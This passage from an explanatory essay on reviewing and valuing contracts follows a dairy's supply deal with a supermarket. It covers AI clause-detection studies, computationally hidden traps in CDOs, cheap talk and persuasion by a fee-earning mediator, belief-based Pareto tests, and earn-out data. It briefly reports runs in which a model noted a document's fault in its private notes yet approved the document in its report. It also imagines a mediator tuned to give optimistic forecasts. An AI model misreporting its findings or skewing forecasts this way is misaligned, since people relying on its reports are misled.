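When a relevant clause existed, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered that there was none 7% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1%, and one compressed open model 31%.

Newer models can do much better if they see the whole text. In one of Fukui's experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 read two long documents, a fund prospectus and a specification for clinical software, and found the planted conflicts 87.5% of the time. When Fukui divided each document among five copies of the model and combined their reviews into one report, the detection rate fell to 15%, because usually no copy saw both halves of a conflict. Fukui tested ten models, and every one that could find such conflicts when it read alone lost at least two thirds of that ability when the work was divided. AI products often divide long documents without telling the user. In some runs, a model correctly described the document's fault in its private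 notes but still approved the document in its report.

Length can be a problem even for a single reader. Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *ContraVis*, planted five contradictions in each of four contracts. A model working alone found three of the five in the contracts of 15 and 31 pages, but only one of the five in those of 47 and 55 pages. When the researchers gave the model a map linking each paragraph to those it referred to or resembled, it found 15 of the 20 contradictions instead of 8, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 13. This trade is worthwhile for the dairy, because it can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, while a missed contradiction may cost it thousands. The study covered only four contracts, so the exact figures are weak evidence.

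Recent models did worse on a broader test. Japanese government agencies publish model contracts with an official commentary, and *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) measured how many of the commentary's points AI models raised when reviewing such contracts. Claude Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of them, though this figure may be too high because it also graded the answers. Open models small enough to run on a single graphics card covered 17 to 24%. Shin's own model, one of these, was weakest on the clauses a party most needs to find, those that favour the other side.

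These differences matter when an AI reader reports that it found nothing. Suppose the dairy thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden conflict between two clauses. A clean report lowers that chance to about 3% if the reader finds 87.5% of such conflicts, but only to about 18% if it finds 15%. The two reports may look identical, so the dairy should find out whether a single model read the whole contract. It will also learn more by asking the model to quote every clause under which the dairy could owe money than by asking whether the contract is sound, because it can check a quotation against the text in seconds but has no quick way to check that nothing is wrong.

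### Limiting the cost of a missed clause

Since neither people nor models find everything, a party may also want to reduce the harm that a missed clause can do.

A standard form reduces the reading needed for each deal because many deals use the same text. If the dairy already knows a model contract from its trade association, it only has to study the changes. Rasmusen warns that a familiar-looking form may hide a few unusual clauses, but a program that compares two texts word by word will show them all. The drawback is that a form written for farms that deliver every day may not suit a dairy that delivers twice a week, and every change made to fix this is new text to read.

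A cap limits the total that a party can owe:

> "The Supplier's total liability in a Contract Year shall not exceed €40,000."

This would reduce the shortfall penalty from 60,000 to 40,000 and its average cost from 15,000 to 10,000, so the dairy's gain would rise to 20,000. The supermarket would lose 5,000 on average and could ask for half a cent less per litre in return, which would bring the gain back to 15,000. The dairy would still be better protected, because the cap would also apply to any penalties it had overlooked. But a cap doesn't cover lost income, for instance if the supermarket ends the contract early, and it is worth little if another clause lifts it. The models in ContractEval did badly on unlimited liability, so the dairy should do its own search of the text for words such as "unlimited", "in full" and "notwithstanding".

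The parties can also make the summary binding. It isn't enough to agree that the summary prevails where the two texts conflict, because a summary that leaves out the penalty doesn't clearly contradict it. The clause has to go further:

> "The Supplier owes no payment that the summary does not list."

The dairy could then find everything it might have to pay on one page. But both companies would have to draft that page as carefully as a contract, and it would grow as they added exceptions. They might also argue over whether a short sentence in the summary covers a long clause. The method probably works best for a plain list of payments and the events that trigger them.

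Finally, the dairy can refuse any clause that nobody can explain. It can ask the mediator what triggers the clause, who then pays and how much, and ask for an example with figures. If the example goes into the contract, the supermarket can't easily adopt a different reading later. Some terms are too complex for anyone to value, and refusing them may be the only protection.

Refusing a complicated clause can also be a mistake, because the clause may benefit both sides. In another outcome of Rasmusen's game, the dairy rejects every complicated clause without reading it, the supermarket stops proposing any, and both lose the value such clauses could have added. This can happen even when reading a clause takes little effort, if the parties distrust each other enough. If the supermarket insists on an unexplained clause, the dairy can still calculate when to walk away. Without that clause, the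 contract is worth 15,000 euros more to the dairy than selling to the wholesaler, so the dairy should refuse if it expects the clause to cost it more than that.

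## Terms whose value cannot feasibly be computed

A party can be unable to work out the value of a deal even when it has found every clause and knows every relevant probability, because the calculation would take too long for any computer.

### A bonus that depends on a factor

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives the simplest example. A seller multiplies two large numbers and puts the 1,000-digit result in a contract, where it takes up one paragraph. The contract pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole percentage, is the last digit of one of the number's factors.

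Suppose the supermarket's 100,000-euro bonus worked this way, using two prime numbers. Everyone agrees that unemployment has a 40% chance of rounding to 3% and practically no chance of rounding to 1%, 7% or 9%. If the contract contained the small number 39,888,977, a computer would quickly factor it into 5,683 × 7,019. One of the primes ends in 3, so the bonus would be worth 40,000 euros.

Given a 1,000-digit number ending in 7, the dairy can work out that its two prime factors end either in 3 and 9 or in 1 and 7. The bonus is worth 40,000 euros in the first case and nothing in the second. The dairy can't tell which case applies, because no known method could factor such a number on an ordinary computer in any plausible time, though a large enough quantum computer could. The supermarket knows the answer because it chose the primes.

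The dairy should count the bonus as worth nothing or ask to see the primes, because a supermarket that wants to save money would choose primes ending in 1 and 7. The dairy shouldn't value the bonus at 20,000 euros, halfway between its possible values. The supermarket can easily prove what this contract is worth by showing the primes, which a computer can multiply in a fraction of a second.

### Bad loans in a few pools

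Nobody sells contracts like that, but Arora and colleagues argue that a similar problem can arise with collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which played a major part in the 2008 financial crisis. To make a CDO, a bank pools many mortgages or other debts and sells investors claims on the payments. The safest claims get paid first, so the investors who hold them lose money only if many borrowers default.

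The model works like this:

1. The bank owns loans in many *asset classes*, such as mortgages in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores.
2. A few classes are bad, and every loan in them will default. The bank knows which classes these are, while investors know only roughly how many there are. Any other loan has an even chance of defaulting, and loans from different classes default independently.
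3. The bank builds many pools, each with loans from different classes, and publishes the contents of every pool.
4. A pool pays its investors a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default, in which case it pays nothing.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 classes of loans, 40 of them bad, and puts loans into 1,000 pools of 100. Each pool pays a million euros unless more than 65 of its loans default. In a pool without bad loans, about 50 default, with a standard deviation of 5, so the limit is three standard deviations above the average. If the bank fills the pools at random, each gets about four bad loans, which hardly changes its chance of paying.

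The bank could instead put 30 bad loans into each of 130 pools. About half of the other 70 loans in these pools also default, which brings the average to 65, right at the limit. Nearly half of the rigged pools then fail:

| | Pools expected to fail | Investors receive on average |
|---|---|---|
| No bad classes | 1 | 999 million euros |
| 40 bad classes, spread at random | 3 | 997 million euros |
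| 40 bad classes, concentrated in 130 pools | 60 | 940 million euros |

The limit of three standard deviations and the figure of six standard deviations of bad loans follow a talk by Arora, Barak and colleagues, *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*. The trick resembles an election in which most people vote by tossing a coin, so a fairly small group that votes the same way can decide the result.

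If each loan that doesn't default pays about 28,600 euros, the 35 such loans in a pool at the limit just cover the million. The bad classes then reduce total loan payments by about 57 million euros. With random pools, the bank bears nearly all of this loss because it keeps whatever is left after paying investors. With rigged pools, investors lose slightly more than 57 million euros, so the bank gains slightly.

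### Why a real buyer misses the trap

A buyer with unlimited computing power would catch the bank without knowing which classes are bad. It would check each of the more than 10⁷¹ possible sets of 40 classes to see whether some group of pools contains far too many loans from that set. Filling the pools at random almost never produces such a concentration, so the buyer would refuse any portfolio that had one.

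Real buyers usually run simulations, but these are unlikely to detect rigged pools, as Barak explained in a comment on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A simulation might pick 40 classes at random, treat them as bad and count the failed pools. The classes it picks will almost never be the ones the bank has concentrated, so it will predict about three failures whether or not the bank has rigged the pools.

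Better methods examine how loans from each class are spread across the pools. A *graph* shows this with a dot for every class and every pool, and a line between a class and a pool if the pool contains a loan from that class. The trap is a *dense subgraph*, a group of classes and pools with far more lines between them than chance would produce.

The trap is easy to find in the small example, because two rigged pools have about 28 classes in common, compared with about 10 for two honest ones, and a program could compare all 499,500 pairs of pools in seconds. A larger bank can hide the trap by rigging a smaller share of its pools and drawing on a longer list of bad classes, so that two rigged pools have hardly more classes in common than two honest ones.

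Telling a random graph from one in which somebody has hidden a dense patch is called the *planted dense subgraph problem*. Suppose there are N classes, n of them bad, and M pools of D loans, m of them rigged with d bad loans each. Arora and colleagues assume that no efficient algorithm can detect the trap if

(md²/n)² is much smaller than MD²/N,

along with some other conditions on the sizes. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which computer scientists call *polynomial time*. In the small example, the left side is about 8.6 million and the right side is 10,000, so that trap is far too conspicuous to qualify.

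### How large the loss can get

Arora and colleagues' results describe how losses grow with portfolio size but leave out constant factors. To give a sense of scale, the table applies their formulas to 100,000 classes and 10,000 pools of 10,000 loans. It expresses investors' losses as multiples of what the bad classes would have been worth if they had been good.

| Type of pool | Buyer can rule out a trap | Buyer cannot rule out a trap |
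|---|---|---|
| Pays everything or nothing | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Payout shrinks gradually once defaults pass the limit | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Payouts that shrink gradually are closer to those of ordinary CDOs. Rigging still makes them worse, but investors can never lose more than the bad loans would have been worth. The danger is much greater when a bank builds a second CDO out of all-or-nothing pools, with a limit on how many may fail. Rigging that no known algorithm can detect then wipes out nearly the whole payout, whereas filling the pools at random puts almost none of it at risk.

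Honest sellers suffer too, because buyers who can't rule out a trap will price every portfolio as if it contained one. In one worked example, a seller with an average number of bad classes would rather have 90 cents in cash than wait for a euro in loan payments. When buyers can rule out traps, their doubts about quality cost this seller about 2.3% of what the portfolio would be worth with no bad classes, compared with 8.5% when they can't. Selling the loans without pooling them would cost 6.2%, and selling nothing would cost 9%. The percentages depend on figures chosen for illustration, but the example shows how a contract that buyers can't check can be worse for a seller than a simpler one.

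### Why an honest seller can't prove its innocence

Anyone who finds a trap can prove it exists by pointing to the pools and classes involved, since the buyer can check the claim by counting the lines. Nobody knows a comparably short proof that a portfolio contains no trap. The supermarket could settle the value of the factoring bonus by revealing two primes, but a bank has no similar secret. It could publish the list of bad classes, but a buyer would have to trust that the list was complete.

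Complexity theorists conjecture that some questions have short proofs whenever the answer is yes, but not always when it is no. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* examines how detecting a dense patch, locating it and certifying that there is none can differ in difficulty, even for the same kind of random graph.

Waiting to see which loans default helps only sometimes. If every loan in the bad classes defaults, investors can recognise those classes afterwards and check where the bank put them. Suppose instead that loans default at rates between 20% and 80% in good classes and between 50% and 80% in bad ones. Half of the good classes then look just like bad ones, even afterwards. Investors may know that they lost more than expected but be unable to show a court why.

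A contract could fine the bank if anyone finds a trap, but Arora and colleagues point out that a bank may unknowingly create a dense patch when it has to satisfy many constraints in filling its pools. A buyer with more computing power or better luck could then find the patch and collect the fine.

### What the hardness rests on

Arora and colleagues assume that the planted dense subgraph problem is hard and prove that, if so, buyers can't detect certain traps. This assumption is stronger than the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. Such problems might be hard only in rare cases, whereas hiding traps in the contract requires the planted dense subgraph problem to be hard for typical random graphs. Computer scientists call this *average-case hardness*.

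In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. It also published a version for the proof checker Lean. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation neither shows that P equals NP nor provides a practical shortcut for every hard problem. It also doesn't settle the problem discussed here, since the argument about pools requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if the problem takes less than exponential time.

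The closely related *planted clique problem* illustrates the difference. In a random graph where each pair of dots has an even chance of being joined, somebody picks a group of dots and joins every pair in it. The task is to find the group. Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm (2020), in *The Strongish Planted Clique Hypothesis and Its Consequences*, note that the best known algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps for n dots, up to a constant factor in the exponent. With 1,000 dots, that is about 10³⁰ steps if the logarithm is to base 2. Trying every subset, which takes exponential time, would need about 10³⁰¹. The problem was therefore still out of reach, even though the best known algorithm was much faster than exponential.

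OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that, for a problem about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. This strengthens the case that a buyer can't always rely on approximation. But the result is about the hardest cases, and a bank's pools look like random ones.

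The newest work on planted problems does not refute the assumption. In a graph of a million dots, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 33 dots, so a larger planted one is in principle detectable. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) presents a method whose formula implies that the smallest clique it can find in a graph of this size has about 330 dots. The method takes roughly as long as multiplying two matrices with a million rows and columns. Slower algorithms can find somewhat smaller cliques, but none runs in polynomial time once the clique becomes a vanishing fraction of the square root of the number of dots as the graph grows.

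In November 2026, after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Ghosal, Hair and colleagues based an encryption scheme partly on this hardness in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*. They note that nobody has shown that planted clique's hardness carries over to an older assumption, similar to the one about pools, about graphs with two kinds of dots. The evidence for the older assumption is that low-degree polynomials, a broad class of algorithms, fail on the problem it concerns. In *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing*, Skeja, Gutiérrez Espinoza and colleagues (2026) found exactly where such algorithms stop working on the related task of counting the dense groups in a graph.

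This evidence is about known methods. AI systems have recently solved several problems that had resisted people for decades, so a long failure to find a fast algorithm is weaker evidence that none exists than it used to be. If somebody finds one, buyers will be able to check portfolios they can't check now. But a buyer who doesn't have such an algorithm can't value the contract, whether or not the conjecture is true.

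### How far this reaches ordinary deals

The dairy's contract is far simpler than this. Even if it had fifty conditional payments, each depending on a single event, the dairy could value them one at a time, as it did the bonus and the penalty, without considering all 2⁵⁰ combinations.

A commenter on CITP's post objected that many theoretically hard problems are easy at the sizes that occur in practice, and that a buyer may need only an approximate price. The small example above supports the first point, since a simple comparison of pools would reveal the trap that cost investors 59 million euros. Barak conceded that the researchers hadn't studied actual derivatives in detail, but argued that real complications should make the problem harder. That seems plausible for the pricing problem in general, though it doesn't show that any particular bank's portfolio was large enough to hide a trap.

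The crisis offers better evidence of ordinary secrecy than of values that couldn't feasibly be computed. Beltran, Cordell and Thomas (2016), in *Asymmetric Information and the Death of ABS CDOs*, show that sellers of CDOs had better information than buyers, which could explain why trading dried up. A shorter, 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes the Abacus deal. US regulators alleged that Goldman Sachs had let an investor who was betting against the mortgages help choose them. Two banks that didn't know this, and couldn't have learned it by computing, lost almost a billion dollars within months.

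The dairy could face a similar problem. Suppose the supermarket lists 100 of its shops and promises the bonus unless more than 65 of them miss their sales targets. If each shop has an even chance of missing, the bonus looks 99.9% certain. But if the supermarket has included 30 shops it is about to close, the chance is only about 55%. The dairy can't discover this from a single list, however powerful its computers are. If a thousand suppliers had similar contracts and compared their lists, the closing shops might stand out. The difficulty of finding dense patches would matter only in that case, which is easier to imagine when one AI agent writes contracts for thousands of suppliers at once.

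Contracts that refer to each other can cause problems even when there are only two. Suppose the supermarket promises to pay the dairy one cent per litre more than it pays the neighbouring dairy, and promises the neighbour one cent more than it pays the first dairy. No pair of prices satisfies both contracts. If the supermarket instead promised each dairy the same price as the other, any price would satisfy both contracts, and neither dairy could tell what it would earn. Larger networks of contracts can be hard to work out even when they are consistent. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2019) cites work showing that it can become much harder to determine who owes what in a network of banks once they insure each other's debts.

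### Restricting contracts to forms that a party can value

Zuckerman's solution to rigged pools is to require the bank to follow a published pattern of lines between classes and pools, called an *expander graph*. Any small group of classes in the graph is connected to nearly as many different pools as possible, so no such group can be concentrated in a few pools. The bank still decides which class goes where, but it gains little by choosing cleverly. Buyers only need to confirm that it followed the pattern.

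This works because building a graph that provably has no dense patches is much easier than testing someone else's graph for them. Suppose each class appears in 100 pools, and any small group of classes reaches at least 95 different pools per class. If the pools' payouts shrink gradually, moving the bad loans around can then change investors' total payout by at most 10% of the value missing from those loans. The result holds even if all the loans depend on the state of the economy, but it requires each class to appear in a fairly small share of the pools. Investors still lose money on bad loans that are spread evenly.

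Arora and colleagues would change the payout rule. Current designs are vulnerable because they count defaults, and about √D bad loans are enough to shift the count in a pool of D loans. In a talk, they propose a "tree of majorities" instead. For example, the loans could form groups of three, with each group counting as good or bad according to its majority. These groups would then form groups of three, and so on until one result remained. In a pool of 10,000 loans, changing the odds substantially would take roughly 330 bad loans instead of 100. Known algorithms would find a trap that dense more easily. The researchers call this a proof of concept, and it doesn't yet handle the complications of real finance.

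Ordinary contracts allow simpler versions of the same idea:

| Term that is hard to value | Form that is easier to value |
|---|---|
| A bonus paid only if enough shops on a list meet their targets | A fixed amount for each shop that does |
| A list that the supermarket chooses | A list that the dairy chooses or that both draw at random |
| A price tied to another supplier's contract | A price tied to a published index |
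| A formula that depends on a secret number | The same formula with the secret attached |

A payment per shop reduces the harm from a rigged list. At 2,000 euros for each shop that meets its target, the dairy expects 100,000 euros from an honest list and 70,000 from one with 30 shops that are certain to miss their targets. With the all-or-nothing bonus, it would expect only about 55,000 from the rigged list. If every supplier received the same payment per shop and each shop appeared on equally many lists, the supermarket couldn't reduce its total bill by rearranging the lists, because any money one supplier lost would go to other suppliers.

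Zuckerman warns that a seller that derives its random choices from something like the current time can try many possible times and use the one that suits it best. The two companies could avoid this by using numbers from a future public lottery, if they fix the rule for turning those numbers into a list before the draw.

The dairy can still accept a term it can't value if it knows the most the term could cost. If the term can cost at most 10,000 euros of the dairy's 15,000 euro gain, the dairy can sign. If the term can only add to what the dairy receives, the dairy can value it at zero and sign too. If nothing limits the cost, the dairy should ask for a limit below 15,000 euros or have the term removed.

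## Pricing conditional payments without the proposer's forecast

Under the contract, the supermarket's sales must pass a threshold for the bonus of 100,000 euros to be paid. The contract doesn't include the probability of this, so the dairy has been using the mediator's figure of 60%. Before deciding whether to believe that figure, the dairy can work out the lowest probability of the bonus at which the contract is worth signing.

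### The break-even probability

Suppose a deal is worth A to a party if some event doesn't happen and A + B if it does. The event has probability p, and the fallback is worth F. The deal beats the fallback if

A + pB > F, which means p > (F − A)/B.

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, the chance at which the deal is worth exactly as much as the fallback. For the dairy, F is 400,000 euros and B is 100,000, while A has shrunk as the dairy learned more about the contract:

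| What the dairy has taken into account | Worth without the bonus | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bare proposal | 380,000 | 20% |
| Also the cream sales it would lose to the exclusivity clause | 370,000 | 30% |
| Also the average cost of the shortfall penalty | 355,000 | 45% |

Whether the dairy should sign now depends on the forecast, which mattered little under the bare proposal. The supermarket's sales would have passed the threshold in four of the past ten years, so the dairy estimates the chance at 40%. At the mediator's estimate of 60%, the contract is worth 415,000 euros, which is 15,000 more than the wholesaler's offer. At 40%, it is worth 395,000 euros, which is 5,000 less than that offer.

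The gain equals B times the difference between p and the break-even probability, so each percentage point is worth 1,000 euros to the dairy. A larger bonus for a harder target lowers the break-even probability but makes errors in estimating p more expensive. If the bonus were 450,000 euros, the dairy would need only a 10% chance to break even. If it believed the chance was 12%, it would expect to gain 9,000 euros, but if the true chance was 6%, it would lose 18,000 on average, and few people can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

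For a payment that the party owes, the inequality turns round. At a 60% chance of the bonus, the contract was worth 430,000 before the dairy counted the 60,000-euro penalty, so the dairy could have accepted any chance of a shortfall below 30,000/60,000, or 50%. If both chances are in doubt, the dairy can write q for the chance of a shortfall and check whether

p > 30% + 0.6q.

The dairy's estimate of 25% for q gives the 45% break-even probability in the table. If the dairy could cheaply arrange to buy milk from a neighbour in bad years, reducing q to 15%, the break-even probability would fall to 39%, and the contract would just pass at the dairy's own estimate.

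### A forecast from someone who wants a signature

Suppose demand for the supermarket's milk is either strong, which gives the bonus a 60% chance of being paid, or weak, which gives it a 20% chance. The dairy thinks the two are equally likely, which matches its overall estimate of 40%. The mediator has seen the supermarket's sales data and knows which is true. The company that runs the mediator earns 3,000 euros for every signed contract.

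If the dairy could count on an honest report, it would sign when demand was strong and refuse when it was weak, gaining 15,000 euros half of the time, or 7,500 on average. But if the dairy signed whenever the mediator reported 60%, the company would have the mediator report 60% regardless of demand and earn its fee every time. The dairy would then learn nothing from the figure, so it should stay with its own 40% and refuse. Economists call a statement like this *cheap talk*, because the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. The company also loses its fee, even when demand is strong and the 60% is true.

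The dairy may not know what kind of mediator it is dealing with. Imagine 100 mediators, 40 of them honest. About 20 of the honest ones would report 60%, because demand is strong half of the time, and so would all 60 of the others. Among the 80 that report 60%, the average chance of a bonus is

(20 × 60% + 60 × 40%)/80 = 45%,

which is exactly the break-even probability. The dairy should therefore sign on the mediator's word only if it already thought the mediator was more than 40% likely to be honest.

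Cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides' interests overlap enough. Suppose the chance of the bonus is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the company cares about the dairy's results but would accept the dairy losing up to 10,000 euros to get a signature. The company then wants the dairy to sign whenever the chance is above 35%. A recommendation to sign means the chance averages 67.5%, so the dairy should follow it. But the mediator could give any figure that gets the dairy to sign, so a precise "82%" would tell the dairy no more than "above 35%".

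A forecast can be biased without anyone lying. If the company kept adjusting its mediator to get more proposals accepted, the mediator could end up making optimistic forecasts even if the company never asked for them.

### Steering a decision with true results

A proposer that always tells the truth can still steer the dairy by choosing what to find out. Say the supermarket test-sells the milk in a few shops and promises to publish the result, whatever it is. It picks shops where the milk sells well, so the trial always succeeds if demand is strong, and succeeds 60% of the time even if demand is weak. In 100 cases like this, the results would be:

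| | Trial succeeds | Trial fails |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demand (60% chance of the bonus) | 50 | 0 |
| Weak demand (20% chance of the bonus) | 30 | 20 |

After a success, the chance of the bonus is

(50 × 60% + 30 × 20%)/80 = 45%.

That is just enough for the dairy to sign, and a slightly stricter trial would give it a definite reason to. Without a trial, the dairy would always refuse, but now it signs 80% of the time. It draws the right conclusion from every result and still gains nothing on average, because the supermarket designed the trial to bring the dairy only to its break-even point. Economists call this *Bayesian persuasion*.

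The dairy should ask how often the trial would have succeeded if demand were weak or, better still, it can choose the shops itself. If the trial in those shops still always succeeded with strong demand but succeeded only 10% of the time with weak demand, the dairy would gain 6,250 euros on average. It should also not reveal its break-even probability to the supermarket, which needs that number to design a trial that is only just convincing.

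### Backing different forecasts

Two parties who disagree about the future can still make a deal by letting the payment depend on what happens. Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* describes *contingent contracts* (promises of the form "if this happens, we do that") as a way to avoid a risky compromise between predictions.

Suppose the dairy had come to believe the 60% forecast, while the supermarket privately thought the chance was 30%. Without the bonus, the dairy would need at least 45,000 euros more to sign and the supermarket would pay at most 35,000 more, so no fixed sum would suit both. The bonus suits both because the dairy values it at 60,000 and the supermarket expects it to cost 30,000. The dairy expects to gain 15,000 and the supermarket 5,000, and neither has to persuade the other. Such a contract can also expose a bluff,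 share a risk or give a party a reason to work harder.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *Speculative Contracts*, view such contracts less favorably, as bets between parties whose beliefs differ, perhaps because some are over-optimistic. A proposer can then use a menu of contracts to find out who is optimistic. For example, the supermarket might offer each supplier a choice between 30,000 euros for certain and a conditional bonus of 100,000 euros. A supplier that cares only about expected value and chooses the bonus must think it has at least a 30% chance of earning it. If the true chance is 20%, the supermarket saves an average of 10,000 euros on each supplier that makes this mistake.

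### When the parties agree only because they disagree

In the example with the private 30% forecast, both companies would sign a contract that leaves them worse off together. The bonus only moves money between them. Excluding the bonus, the dairy loses 45,000 euros compared with its fallback and the supermarket gains 35,000, so the contract costs them 10,000 euros in total, whatever happens to sales.

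Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that agreement of this kind shouldn't count in a deal's favour. The *Pareto principle* holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country offered a free bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group wants modern life to replace the old ways and expects the bridge to make that happen. Everyone else wants to keep the old ways and expects the bridge to add only a little convenience. They all want the bridge, but the two groups can't both be right about what it will do. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and thinks it gives an outside body no reason to fund the bridge.

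The same thing happens in betting. Two rational people can agree to a gamble because they disagree about the probabilities, or about both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn the objection into a test. A deal *no-betting-Pareto dominates* the fallback if it meets two conditions:

1. Every party that the deal affects prefers it to the fallback, given its own beliefs.
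2. There is a single belief under which all of those parties would prefer it.

The shared belief only has to exist, and nobody has to hold it. In one of their examples, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than 100 dollars a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. If they bet their dollars on it, each expects to end up with 1.33 dollars. But Ann gains only if the chance is above a half and Bill only if it is below a half, so the bet fails the second condition.

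*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Agnes, who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own million dollars. Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30%. He offers to pay the million in return for half of the profit, so he will either lose $1 million or gain $4.5 million. He breaks even if the chance of success is 1/5.5, or about 18%, and Agnes gains at any chance above zero. Both would still want the deal if they shared a belief of, say, 50%, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

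Beliefs should be treated differently from tastes because beliefs can be wrong. Gayer and colleagues compare two people who each pay 100 dollars for a ring, one because she finds it beautiful and the other because she thinks it can foretell the future. A seller who doesn't believe in magic can sell to the first without worry, but the second sale works only because either the buyer or the seller is mistaken.

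If both companies care only about expected value, the dairy gains from the contract when the chance of the bonus is above 45%. If the supermarket would pay up to 35,000 euros extra, it gains only when the chance is below 35%, so there is no shared belief under which both expect to gain. If it would pay up to 70,000, both expect to gain under any shared belief between 45% and 70%, and both would also gain from a fixed payment between 45,000 and 70,000 euros. A mediator that knew both companies' payoffs could check whether such a shared belief exists without knowing what either company believes, which Gilboa and colleagues count as a practical advantage. The dairy can't check this alone because it doesn't know the supermarket's payoffs.

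The test also cannot replace the dairy's own check. A contract that passes because both companies would gain if the chance were 60% still loses the dairy money if the chance is actually 40%. A dairy with better information than the supermarket could also profit from a contract that fails the test.

Gayer and colleagues consider a stricter test, which requires every party to gain under each party's actual belief. In their example, Ada must work 16 hours a day for three years to build a company that she thinks has a 90% chance of success. Babbage thinks the chance is 30%, which is enough for him to invest, but at those odds he would tell his own daughter not to do what Ada is doing. The deal passes the original test because both would want it at 90%, but it fails the stricter one because Ada would not gain at 30%.

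Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, proposes a test between the two, in which the shared belief must match whatever the parties already agree on. Alice and Bob buy a 90-dollar pillow and disagree about whether it contains feathers or polyester. They agree there is a 10% chance that it contains goose down, in which case they can resell it for 150 dollars and share the profit. Otherwise they cut it open, and whoever guessed wrong pays for the pillow and gives the other 10 dollars. The bet passes the original test because both would gain if the chance of goose down were 70%. It fails Qu's test because, at the agreed 10%, they will probably destroy a good pillow, so at least one of them must lose on average.

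All these tests assume that each party has a definite probability in mind. People who know little about an event may instead consider a range of probabilities and judge a deal by the worst of them, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, revise the test so that a deal can pass if there is a shared range of probabilities under which every party's worst case improves.

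For example, an ice-cream seller might earn an extra 10,000 euros if the summer is dry, and an umbrella seller the same if it is wet. A broker offers to pool the money, keep 200 euros and give each seller 4,900. If both think the chance of a dry summer could be anything from 30% to 70%, each seller's expected extra earnings without the deal could be as low as 3,000 euros, so both are better off with it in the worst case. Yet no single probability justifies the deal to both, because the ice-cream seller needs the chance of a dry summer to be below 49% and the umbrella seller needs it to be above 51%. The original test would reject the deal as a bet, although it reduces both sellers' risk. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* proves that the revised test gives the same answer as the original when every party's fallback is certain, so the revision matters mainly when the fallback is uncertain.

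### Conditional payments in company sales

Company sales provide evidence of how conditional payments turn out. In an *earn-out*, the buyer pays part of the price only if the company meets targets after the sale, which lets a hopeful seller and a doubtful buyer agree on terms. In the records of SRS Acquiom, a firm that represents sellers, earn-outs appeared in 24% of private-company sales outside the life sciences in 2025, up from 17% in 2014–2022 (*M&A Earnout and Milestone Trends*, 2026). S&P Global (2025) found that earn-out sales by private equity and venture capital funds totaled $51 billion in the year to October 2025, the most since at least 2018.

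Sellers usually get something, but much less than the maximum:

| | Payments that succeeded at least in part | Share of the maximum money paid |
|---|---|---|
| 100 company sales, excluding life sciences | 59% of deals | 21% |
| Nearly 350 life sciences sales | 22% of milestones due | 19% |

The 100 sales closed between 2021 and mid-2024, so some earn-outs may still pay more. A low share also doesn't prove that the sellers were fooled, since they may have thought the earn-out was unlikely to pay and negotiated a good price without it. The dairy should still treat the maximum bonus as an upper limit rather than the expected payment. If its bonus did no better than these earn-outs, it would be worth about 21,000 euros, and the contract would be worth 24,000 euros less than the fallback.

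When a sale closes, buyers must estimate an earn-out's value for their accounts. In Duff & Phelps' *2012 Contingent Consideration Study* (2012), the median estimate for earn-outs with a cap was 49% of the maximum. This is more than twice the 21% that SRS Acquiom found sellers had received, but the samples are a decade apart, and the first figure is a median while the second is a share of all the earn-out money.

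Evidence on the quality of such estimates is mixed. *Earnouts in Corporate Acquisitions* (2018) found no significant change in buyers' estimates after the sale. If sellers had used earn-outs to signal hidden strengths, the estimates should have risen as buyers discovered them, so the study concludes that earn-outs mostly deal with plain uncertainty. But *Fair Value of Earnouts* (Ferguson, Hu and Lam, 2024) found that many Australian buyers set their initial estimates too high, then later reduced them and reported the difference as profit. Good auditors made this less common. Because these estimates are prepared for shareholders, a seller would be wrong to take one as a sign that the buyer expected to pay.

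The buyer may also influence whether the company meets its targets. *Do earnouts create the right incentives?* (2025) examined deals from 1998 to 2017 and found that buyers reduced their reported earnings during the earnout period to avoid or lower the payment, more through business decisions than through accounting choices. Sellers received less as a result.

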